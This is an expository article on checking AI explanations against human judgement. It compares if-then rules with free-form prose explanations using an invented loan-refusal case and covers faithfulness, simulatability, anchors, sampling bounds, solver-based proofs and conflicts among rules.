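# Checking AI explanations against human judgement: rule-based and free-form explanations

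## What it means to check an explanation against human judgement

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most such systems learn from data how to turn an input (a loan application, a question, a photograph) into an output, and the resulting computation is usually too large for anyone to follow. An explanation is a shorter account, given with the output, of why the system produced it. Some explanations are if-then rules, and others are a few sentences of ordinary prose, often written by a language model (a program that generates text). The system whose outputs need explaining is called the task model.

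Some systems don't need to explain their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes do little harm or long use has earned the system enough trust. They argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody can fully specify what the system should do and so nobody can test for it directly. A bank can measure how often its loan model predicts default correctly, but it cannot fully specify "fair" or list every situation in which the model will go wrong. Looking at the reasons for a decision is one way to catch what the tests miss. Lenders are also legally required to give clear explanations when they deny a loan, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial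 Lending*.

An explanation can be wrong and still read as well as a right one. Chen and colleagues describe two notices that a credit rating agency might send to the same customer. In one, the agency praises her for using little of her available credit and says that lower use is better. In the other, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. Both notices explain the same score after the fact, but even with both she cannot work out how the agency arrives at the score or what to do about it.

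Language models make this harder. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the same process that produced the answer also produces the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this process has no access to information about how the model reached its prediction. They also cite experiments in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

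### One refusal, two explanations

Take an invented case. A bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns $26,000 a year and has been in her job for fourteen months. One version of the bank's letter gives her a rule:

> If yearly income is below $30,000 and time in the current job is under two years, the model refuses the loan.

Another version gives her a paragraph:

> We turned down your application mainly because your income is modest for the sum you asked for and you have not been in your job for long. A longer spell of steady work would strengthen a future application.

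The first is a rule-based explanation. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of conditions on the model's inputs such that the model always gives the stated output when all of them hold. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022), which also uses a refusal rule about income and employment history as its example, takes three requirements from earlier work by Rudin and Shaposhnik. The applicant herself must meet the conditions (relevance), every possible applicant who meets them must get the same bad outcome (global consistency), and there should be few enough conditions for a person to take in.

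Some methods allow rules that have exceptions. An anchor, for instance, is a rule that holds with high probability. A rule's coverage is how often its conditions hold, and its precision is how often the model gives the stated output when they do. Suppose 80 of the bank's last 1,000 applicants met both conditions and the model refused 76 of them. On those records, the rule has a coverage of 8% and a precision of 95%. It might do as an anchor, but it isn't an exact rule, because four applicants met the conditions and got their loans.

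The paragraph is a free-form explanation. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, describes free-text explanations as justifications that are not limited to the words of the input. They are therefore more expressive than highlighted passages and generally easier to read, and they suit tasks where the explanation needs outside knowledge. A language model can write one after its answer, to justify it (a post-hoc explanation), or before its answer, as step-by-step working (a chain-of-thought explanation).

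Whether an explanation is worded as a rule or as prose is a separate matter from where its content comes from. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, lists text, tables and matrices as ways to show the same rule, and treats a decision tree as a diagram carrying similar information. Chen and colleagues give a rule written for an applicant in plain English: the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose average months in file fell below 48. That sentence has a condition, a result and a count, and anyone with the records can test it. Conversely, a language model can write an if-then rule that nobody derived from the task model's behaviour. Its conditions are as easy to test as any other rule's, but there is no evidence for them until someone does.

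Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, built this separation into an experiment. They first measured which parts of a passage most influenced a model's answer to a question. They then put that evidence into words in two ways, using a fixed template and using a language model told to improve the wording without adding anything. Another language model tried to predict the task model's answers to further questions. The template naming the most influential sentence raised the predictor's exact-match score by 9.9 to 16.9 points, depending on the task model, while the smoother rewording raised it by 1.7 to 2.4. Since the rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, it may have dropped useful detail. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn of more serious errors, since a language model that narrates a faithful explanation can leave out causal claims, over-interpret them or invent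 new ones. If the bank had a chatbot turn its rule into a friendly paragraph, a successful test of the rule would not carry over to the paragraph.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Simulatability is how well a reader given the explanation can predict what the task model will do.

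Suppose engineers open up the bank's model and find a long formula over forty features. Recent applications for credit elsewhere dominate it, and income and time in the job play no part. The paragraph in the letter is still plausible, since most people would expect a bank to care about pay and steady work, but it is not faithful. It also doesn't help a reader predict that the model would refuse a well-paid surgeon who applied for six credit cards last month. The two-condition rule is equally unfaithful, yet it could predict very well wherever it applies if people with low pay and new jobs nearly always have many recent credit applications. A printout of the whole formula would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with decision trees, noting that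 it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree of five.

There are real examples of rules that predict without being faithful. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents a rule whose conditions were met by 700 earlier cases, and the model predicted a high risk of default in all of them. The paper states that such rules summarise patterns in the model's predictions and do not explain its computations.

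Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, which also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing. Plausible explanations are most dangerous when people mistake them for faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

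Instead of rating an explanation, people can use it to predict the model's output. The prediction is then checked against the actual output, so the reader's opinion of the explanation does not affect the result. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this alongside a mechanical test called fidelity. If a computer can run the explanation, as with a list of rules, one runs it and counts how often its output agrees with the task model's. If not, people can use the explanation to make the predictions themselves.

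How much a good score proves is disputed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own outputs improved other models' predictions of the explaining models' behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and interprets this as evidence that the explanations carry real information about how the models decide. The explanations do seem to carry information about behaviour, but the rule with 700 matching cases is a reason not to conclude more than that. It also predicts behaviour, and its makers say it leaves the computation unexplained.

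### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part and how real the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, doing their actual work. For the bank, loan officers would review real refusals, and the test would measure whether the explanation helps them catch more wrong or discriminatory ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same job. This evaluation provides the most direct evidence available, but it is slow and expensive.

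Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants might read the bank's explanation and predict what the model does with an application, or choose the better of two explanations. These experiments are cheaper and allow more participants, and they suit general questions, such as what kind of explanation people can follow under time pressure. However, success on the simplified task may not carry over to a loan officer's actual work.

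Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of conditions in a rule, as a proxy for explanation quality, without involving people. Few papers go beyond this level to test with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure, or where a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. An experiment on explanations of image classifiers, discussed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), shows why validation matters. It compared automatic faithfulness scores with how much the explanations helped people, and the correlation was negative in two of its three tasks.

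### What readers are asked to do

Most experiments at the human-grounded level use some version of three tasks. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran all three on the same kind of material. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out which foods or medicines suited each one. They chose aliens to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. Each explanation was a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules, and every question concerned a different alien.

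- In the **simulation** task, participants saw the rules and some observations about the alien, and had to make a recommendation that would satisfy it.
- In the **consistency task**, they also saw a recommendation, and had to say whether it fitted the rules and the observations.
- In the **counterfactual** task, one of the observations then changed, and they had to say whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change too.

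Lage and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues both call the consistency task "verification", a term that is easy to misread. The experimenters wrote the explanations by hand to resemble machine-made ones, with no underlying task model, so a perfect score showed only that participants had followed the rules correctly, not that the rules were true of any system. In the bank's case, a reader who sees the rule, the $26,000, the fourteen months and the refusal should answer "consistent", and will be right even if the model uses neither fact. Explanation verification in the full sense requires testing whether the explanation is true of the task model, or whether it helps a person.

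"Counterfactual" also shifts between papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim's main version asks the reader what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hong and Roth use a form of counterfactual simulation that has the advantage of a built-in baseline. A predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a new input $x'$, and predicts the model's answer to $x'$. It then predicts again with the explanation $e$ added:

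$$\hat{y}'_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}'_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

Each prediction is scored against the model's real answer to $x'$, and the value of the explanation is the second score minus the first. Without that subtraction, the explanation would get credit for things any reader could guess, such as that a bank which refused one applicant will probably refuse a poorer one with the same history. The input has to be new because the bank's paragraph opens with "We turned down your application", and a reader asked to predict the original decision could copy it out.

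### Checking the two loan explanations

To test either of the bank's explanations against the model, a checker has to find the cases the explanation covers, derive a prediction for each, and compare the predictions with what the model does.

| Step | The rule | The paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cases | Select applications with income under $30,000 and under two years in the job | Decide what "modest" and "not long" include, and whether the text applies to anyone else |
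| Derive a prediction | Read off the result: refusal | Judge which outcome, if any, the text implies for each new applicant |
| Compare with the model | Run the model on the selected applications and count the refusals | Run the model wherever the text implies an outcome, and count the matches |

The last step is much the same for both kinds of explanation, but the paragraph causes trouble earlier, when readers have to infer a decision from it. If a second applicant earns $26,000 and has held her job for nine years, one reader will infer an approval because the paragraph recommends steady work. Another will object that her income is still modest and that the text doesn't settle the decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports the same split among annotators. A model had explained that a monkey would not outlive a human, because humans live for about 80 years on average. Some annotators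 thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, since the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

The paper's remedy is to have readers judge whether the explanation, together with ordinary human knowledge, logically entails an output for the new case. If it entails none, the case is discarded. Simulation precision is the share of the remaining cases in which the readers' prediction matches the model's output. If the bank's paragraph entailed an outcome for 12 of 20 new applicants and the readers' predictions matched the model's output for 9 of them, its simulation precision would be 75%. The 8 discarded applicants are worth reporting too, because a vague enough paragraph can score well on the very few cases where it entails an outcome.

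The paragraph's second sentence, "A longer spell of steady work would strengthen a future application", needs a separate test because it is about what would change the outcome. Geng and colleagues show how such a claim differs from a rule. A rule covers everyone who meets its conditions, so one approved applicant among them refutes it, whereas a counterfactual explanation needs only one altered version of the application that the model approves. The checker can lengthen the woman's time in her job, change nothing else and run the model again. If her score rises but falls short of approval, the result still supports the bank's sentence, which says only that longer work would "strengthen" an application.

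The rule makes no prediction for the applicant with nine years in her job, so it does not imply that she would get a loan. Where the rule does apply, a programmer can carry out all three steps without asking for anyone's opinion. The first step is the difficult one, because global consistency concerns every combination of the features that the rule leaves out, and the bank's files contain only the people who applied.

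## How far rules can be checked without people

To make up for the missing applicants, the bank can generate artificial applications that meet the rule's conditions, run the model on each one and count the refusals. This works for any model that accepts queries, but the sample may miss exceptions to the rule. If the bank can also write its model as a logical formula, a program can search all possible applications and either find an exception or prove that none exists. For large models, such proofs are slow or infeasible.

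### Testing a rule by sampling

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method that most later work on sampled rules starts from. The method takes one input and the model's answer, and looks for a rule, called an anchor, that almost always keeps the answer the same when the rest of the input changes. In one example, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". Giving each word its own weight would mislead here, because "not" counts towards a positive verdict in this sentence but wouldn't in one that contains "not good".

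Testing the anchor takes other sentences that contain both words. A perturbation distribution, $D$, is a recipe for generating variations on the original input. For text, the recipe replaces words with random others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings, so the sentence might become "This novel is not bad". Restricting the recipe to variations $z$ that satisfy a rule $A$ gives $D(z|A)$, in which "not" and "bad" stay fixed while the other words may change. The rule's precision is the share of these variations on which the model $f$ gives the same answer as on the original input $x$:

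$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right].$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. An anchor $A$ must hold for $x$ itself and have a precision of at least $\tau$, a threshold Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for an arbitrary model, so the method settles for a high probability that the rule is good enough:

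$$P\left(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau\right) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of passing a rule that falls below the threshold, set to 0.05 in the original experiments. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports running the method with $\delta = 0.6$, which it describes as the method's default. Taken literally, that setting guarantees only a 40% chance that the rule reaches the threshold.

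Many rules can pass. A rule that lists every word of the sentence always does, since the model is only being compared with itself, but it is no use for any other sentence. Among the rules that pass, the method therefore prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that an unrestricted variation satisfies the rule:

$$\max_{A} \; \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\left(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau\right) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

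### How many samples one rule needs

Suppose somebody proposes the "not bad" rule in advance and only wants to know whether its precision reaches 0.95. They generate 200 variations, and the model calls 196 of them positive. That is 98%, but a rule with a true precision of 0.95 could do as well by luck. The Chernoff bound limits how likely such luck is. If the true precision is $q$, the probability of seeing a share of at least $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent samples is at most

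$$e^{-n\,\text{KL}(\hat{p},\,q)}, \qquad \text{KL}(\hat{p},q) = \hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two rates are. For $\hat{p} = 0.98$ and $q = 0.95$ it is about 0.0121. With 200 samples, the probability of a lucky result is at most 8.8%, which is too high for $\delta = 0.05$. With 250 samples, of which 245 agree, the bound drops to 4.8% and the rule passes. The value of $q$ at which the bound equals 5% is a lower limit on the rule's precision, about 0.946 after 200 samples and just above 0.95 after 250.

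The number of samples needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, a forerunner of the anchors paper, compared candidate conditions using Hoeffding bounds, which don't account for how little shares near 100% vary from sample to sample. In the example above, a Hoeffding bound would need about 1,665 samples instead of 250.

All of this assumes one rule, chosen beforehand and checked once, but a search tests many rules. If it tests twenty that each fall just short of 0.95, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, up to one bad rule will pass on average. Dividing the 5% among the twenty rules allows each a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which takes about 500 samples per rule. A search that rechecks the counts after every new sample needs an even stricter bound, because each check gives a bad rule another chance to pass.

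### Searching for the rule

The search builds rules from the bottom up. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding one condition. For "This movie is not bad", the first round has five candidates, one for each word. If the search picks "not", the second round tries "not" together with each of the other four words.

Picking the winner means estimating every candidate's precision, and each sample costs a query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and its true precision is the payout rate. A pull means generating one variation that satisfies the rule and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides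 which machines to pull:

1. For every candidate, it keeps the observed share of matching answers, with an upper and a lower confidence bound based on the KL divergence.
2. It draws one new sample for the candidate with the highest observed share, and one for the rival with the highest upper bound.
3. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the leader's lower bound.

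With probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner's true precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. The experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is loose, so the method checks the winner separately against the threshold $\tau = 0.95$. If $\tau$ lies between the winner's two bounds, the method keeps sampling until both are on the same side of it.

A search that keeps only one rule per round cannot undo a poor early choice. The full method therefore uses a beam search, which keeps ten rules per round and returns the passing rule with the greatest coverage. Adding conditions never increases coverage, so the search can discard any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far.

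Each explanation in the 2018 paper took a few seconds to a few minutes. With newer models, querying the model takes up most of the time. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 seconds per anchor for boosted trees (a model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees) but 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model, on sentiment classification. Their own version starts from partly built rules stored for similar inputs, which cut the 513 seconds to 59 but increased the average rule from 4.3 conditions to 5.4.

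Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors by having a program apply each rule to records not used in the search. They used three datasets, on incomes, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations of dataset and model. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. An anchor is therefore usually right where it applies, but a single anchor may apply to very few cases.

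### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

A logic-based explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. For an input $v$ with prediction $c$, a set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x: \; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow f(x) = c,$$

meaning that every possible input $x$ that shares those values with $v$ gets the same prediction. The idea extends to conditions such as "income below $30,000".

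*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checks whether the values chosen in an explanation are enough to guarantee a boosted-tree model's prediction. It translates the model into a formula and uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for an input that keeps the chosen values but gets a different prediction. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the chosen values are sufficient.

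To get a short explanation, the method starts with all of the input's features and tries to remove them one at a time. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes and scores each class with one yes-or-no question. The model classifies a bear as a mammal. The method can remove "no feathers" because producing milk gives the mammal class a score of 0.3615 and no other class can score above 0.2853. When it tries to remove "milk" as well, the solver finds a feathered animal that gives no milk, which the model classifies as a bird. The method therefore keeps "milk" and removes everything else, so the explanation is "if it produces milk, the model predicts mammal". The procedure guarantees that no remaining condition can be removed, but not that the rule is the shortest possible, which is harder to find.

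A solver can also check rules it didn't produce. For a pit viper, the Anchors software gave the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule requires no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked an anchor for every distinct record in five datasets:

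| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in a proved explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| North Carolina reoffending | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are less damaging to anchors than they look. An anchor is only claimed to have 95% precision on variations of one input, so a single counterexample among all possible inputs does not refute that claim. However, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that the original paper also describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter", and one exception refutes that. Some of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains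 Must Be True* (2022) extracted background knowledge about which feature values go together and gave it to the solver, which ruled out some counterexamples. The table is therefore good evidence that a typical anchor is not a guarantee, but the bank cannot use it to estimate how often an anchor would be wrong about a real applicant.

### What proofs cost

Proofs are practical for boosted trees. In tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, checking one anchor took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, and repairing one took up to 8.3 seconds. Searching for the shortest explanation took 63 seconds on the German credit data. However, the method needs a separate solver call for each feature it tries to remove, and in the worst case the solver's work grows exponentially with the size of the model.

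Explanations of neural networks quickly become hard to verify. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed standard verified explanations for networks that classify small images, allowing 60 seconds per query. The average time per image ranged from about 45 minutes for a three-layer network reading handwritten digits to over seven hours for a seven-layer network classifying objects. For the seven-layer digit network, the average explanation contained 452 of the image's 784 pixels. None of these pixels had been shown to be necessary, and all were included because the program ran out of time before it could rule them out.

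De Palma and colleagues therefore list unresolved pixels separately and let them vary in later queries. This makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction. For the same network, their method took less than a third of the time, identified about 207 pixels per image where such a change existed, and left 249 unresolved.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, save time by computing cautious limits on the network's output instead of exact answers. If the limits show that the prediction cannot change, that is certain; otherwise, the question stays open. The limits apply to whole groups of pixels, which matters because two pixels that are irrelevant individually can still change the prediction together. On four small networks for digits and traffic signs, this took 5 to 9 seconds per image, and the explanations still averaged between 122 and 333 pixels. The guarantees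 are also narrower than for the boosted trees, since in both papers each pixel outside the explanation can change only by a small fixed amount.

Another way to reduce the computation is to keep the logic-based approach but drop the requirement of certainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) looks for feature values that preserve the prediction for a required share of inputs, and proves that the share is reached. For decision trees, most of its explanations had about five to nine features, and its method ran orders of magnitude faster than Anchors. Exact counting is infeasible for larger models, so *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses approximate counting or sampling instead. Its result is within a chosen tolerance of the true value with a chosen probability, a guarantee much like that of Anchors.

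### Rules that contradict or repeat each other

A bank that explains thousands of decisions will accumulate thousands of rules, and a program can check them against one another. Suppose the bank tells one customer that it refuses applicants who earn less than $30,000 and have been in their job for under two years, and tells another that it approves homeowners who have never missed a payment. Both rules apply to a homeowner who earns $26,000, has just started a job and has never missed a payment. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call this negative overlap, which occurs when two rules with different predictions apply to the same valid input. To detect it, they combine the conditions of both rules with the background knowledge and have a solver look for an input that satisfies them all. Since the bank's model gives the homeowner only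 one answer, at least one of the rules is wrong about her, and the bank can find this out without running the model.

Siala and colleagues also look for redundancy. A whole rule is redundant if other rules with the same prediction already cover every case it covers. A single condition can be redundant for either of two reasons:

- **Local redundancy:** the rest of the rule already implies the condition. If only people of 18 and over have a salary, then "age above 10" adds nothing to a rule that requires a salary.
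- **Global redundancy:** dropping the condition would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same prediction already cover. If the bank also refuses everyone who earns under $30,000 and has spent two years or more in the job, then "under two years in the job" makes no difference to the refusal.

A redundant condition can mislead readers even when the rule is true. An applicant who reads the longer rule will think her short time in the job counted against her.

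These checks matter even for models that consist of rules, such as decision sets. When two rules in a decision set disagree on an input, the model has to break the tie, so one of the rules will not match the model's prediction. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule with no negative overlap directly gives a sufficient explanation, provided its conditions fix features to particular values. If the rule also has no redundant conditions, the explanation is minimal.

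Few learned decision sets met this standard. Siala and colleagues trained 127 sets with Orange, a data-mining toolkit. The sets averaged 175 rules each, and about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. In 180 sets from Boomer, a library whose rules vote on the outcome, the figure was 99%. Boomer relies on this overlap for its accuracy, but the overlap also means that a reader cannot take any one rule as the reason for an output.

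Decision trees avoid overlap because each input follows exactly one path, but they can contain redundant conditions. Of 196 classification trees built with the scikit-learn library, 175 contained globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of all conditions on average. In trees from a tool that searches for the optimal tree, the share was 10%.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that anchors could conflict but thought it unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision and partly because the procedure for choosing which ones to show favours rules with little overlap. Siala and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiments with four kinds of model on each of the three datasets and found conflicts in all twelve combinations. Among pairs of anchors with different predictions, the conflict rate ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest predicting reoffending, to 9.4%, for a logistic regression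 on loans. For a neural network predicting income, the rate was 3.6%, or 3,212 conflicts among 597 anchors.

This doesn't quite refute the original expectation, because Siala and colleagues compared all the anchors from the validation data, not a selection chosen for low overlap. Their background knowledge also covered only one feature at a time, so it would rule out a length that is both 17 and above 30 but not a husband who has never married. Some of the conflicts may therefore involve only people who couldn't exist. Still, when anchors are collected from many decisions, some will probably conflict.

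Anchors can also contain conditions that the model doesn't use. *A Sea of Words* (2022) describes a text model that ignores the word "indie", yet the word appeared in four anchors. The paper suggests that the search procedure is at fault, because an exhaustive search provably avoids this error. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compared anchors with the path that a tree had followed. On one dataset, less than 20% of an anchor's content was on that path. Evidently, a rule can have high precision even if the model didn't use all of its conditions.

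### What the tests leave open

A precision figure depends on where the samples come from. The model approved four of the 80 applicants who met the bank's rule, so the rule has a precision of 95% on the bank's records. Suppose the model approved those four because they had guarantors, and that it approves anyone who has one. If a sampling program gives a guarantor to half of its artificial applicants, the same rule for the same model has a precision of 50%. Taking more samples would only make the estimate of 50% more exact. The bank has to decide which population it cares about, and neither the Chernoff bound nor KL-LUCB can help with that decision.

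Real sampling programs produce strange inputs. The program in *Anchors* generated the question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" to explain a model's answers about a picture of a dog, and the model also answered "dog" to that question. For photographs, the method keeps the parts of the image named in the anchor and lays another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the results "look nothing like real images". Such inputs can still expose a fault. For example, a model that answers "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What" is not processing the question properly. But these inputs are weak evidence of how often a rule will hold in ordinary use.

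Solvers have a similar problem. A proof covers every combination of values, including absurd ones, and a simple count of inputs weights rare and common combinations equally. Background knowledge can exclude some of the absurd cases, but somebody has to supply it or extract it from data. Siala and colleagues note that a user may leave out constraints she is unaware of.

The tests also don't measure whether a condition means anything to the reader. A solver handles "pixel 212 is dark" the same way as "income is below $30,000". *Anchors* requires conditions that make sense to people, even when the model works with something else, but the researchers decide what makes sense. In one of its examples, the rule explaining why a grammar program tags "play" as a noun is that the previous word is a determiner. A reader who has never heard of determiners can't apply this rule, but that doesn't affect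 its precision.

A rule's length is easier to measure. For a man whose predicted income was close to the model's dividing line, the Anchors software returned a rule with nine conditions, covering his country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, schooling and occupation. The rule describes hardly anyone but him. In Siala and colleagues' replication, the longest anchors had between 12 and 17 conditions, depending on the model and the data. Yu and colleagues use the number of conditions as a stand-in for how understandable a rule is, but admit that the measure is limited. A program can count conditions, but how many are too many depends on what readers can manage. Finding that out takes experiments such as the user study that Ribeiro and colleagues ran on their own rules.

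## How far generated text can be checked without people

A program can test the bank's rule because the rule specifies which applicants it covers. Before the program can test the paragraph about "modest" income, someone has to turn it into a claim with definite conditions, and there is usually more than one way to do that.

Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, show how much the choice of formalisation can affect how well a hypothesis matches a model's answers. Their hypothesis was that the language model GPT-3.5 decides whether a sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither by comparing the two phrase by phrase and then applying fixed rules to the results. They built two working versions of this hypothesis. The first compares every type of phrase with every other, so the subject of one sentence can contradict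 the object of the other, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 in 46.8% of cases. The second leaves out comparisons that seemed unlikely to matter, and it agreed in 55.6% of cases. Both are reasonable ways to formalise the hypothesis, so a low score may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that it was formalised badly.

Splitting a text into single claims narrows the choice. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this with text that a language model writes about a clinical prediction. It also describes how Javadov and colleagues test a model's report that it relied on an image, by removing the image and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. The bank could likewise test its paragraph by raising the applicant's income, but someone would still have to decide how much to raise it, and whether "mainly because your income is modest" means that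 more income alone should reverse the decision.

### What structure makes checkable

*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) defines three classes of explanation, each more structured than the last. Its examples come from systems that judge whether a claim is true by comparing it with evidence.

| Class | Parts | What a program could check |
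|---|---|---|
| Free-form | A sequence of propositions | Whether any propositions contradict one another (coherence) |
| Deductive | Propositions and a relation that links them | Also whether the reasoning is circular, whether every proposition leads to the prediction, and whether any is superfluous |
| Argumentative | Arguments, with one relation for support and another for attack | Also whether the arguments for the prediction can answer attacks, and whether their strength matches the model's confidence |

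In a free-form verdict on a post about Alan Turing, a fact-checking website calls the post mostly true, says there is no evidence that Turing inspired Apple's logo, and adds that his death deserves a closer look. These statements don't contradict one another, and there is little else to check about their form. A deductive explanation for the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years would link "daffodils are perennials" to "perennials live for at least two years", and then link that to the claim.

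Once somebody has recorded the links, a program can measure how much of the explanation bears on the prediction $\hat{y}$. For an explanation with $N$ propositions, the score for weak relevance is

$$\text{Rel}_{\text{weak}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{path}(p_i, \hat{y}),$$

where $\text{path}(p_i, \hat{y})$ is 1 if some chain of links leads from proposition $p_i$ to the prediction, and 0 otherwise. If the bank's explanation had four propositions and one of them, about the state of the economy, led nowhere, it would score 75%. Strong relevance requires a direct link from every proposition. The daffodil explanation fails that requirement, because its first proposition reaches the claim only through the second.

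Kotonya and Toni propose the framework without testing it in experiments, and they leave the hardest step to its users. They count chain-of-thought explanations as deductive, but a language model's reasoning isn't already split into propositions with the links between them marked, so users have to do this themselves. Even coherence, the simplest property, is hard to specify. Their definition rules out contradictions among the propositions, but their scoring formula checks for contradictions with the prediction and the input.

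Most of these properties also concern only the text. Suppose the bank writes that the applicant's income is low, that people with low incomes often miss payments, and that it therefore refuses the loan. This explanation is coherent, fully relevant and not circular, even if the model uses only recent applications for credit. The requirement that arguments match the model's confidence does involve the model, but a confidence score doesn't show why the model reached its decision. A program has to run the model to check whether the text describes it accurately.

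### Changing the input

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to answer questions and explain their answers. They trained another model to insert a few words into each question. If the answer changes and the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the explanation fails the test.

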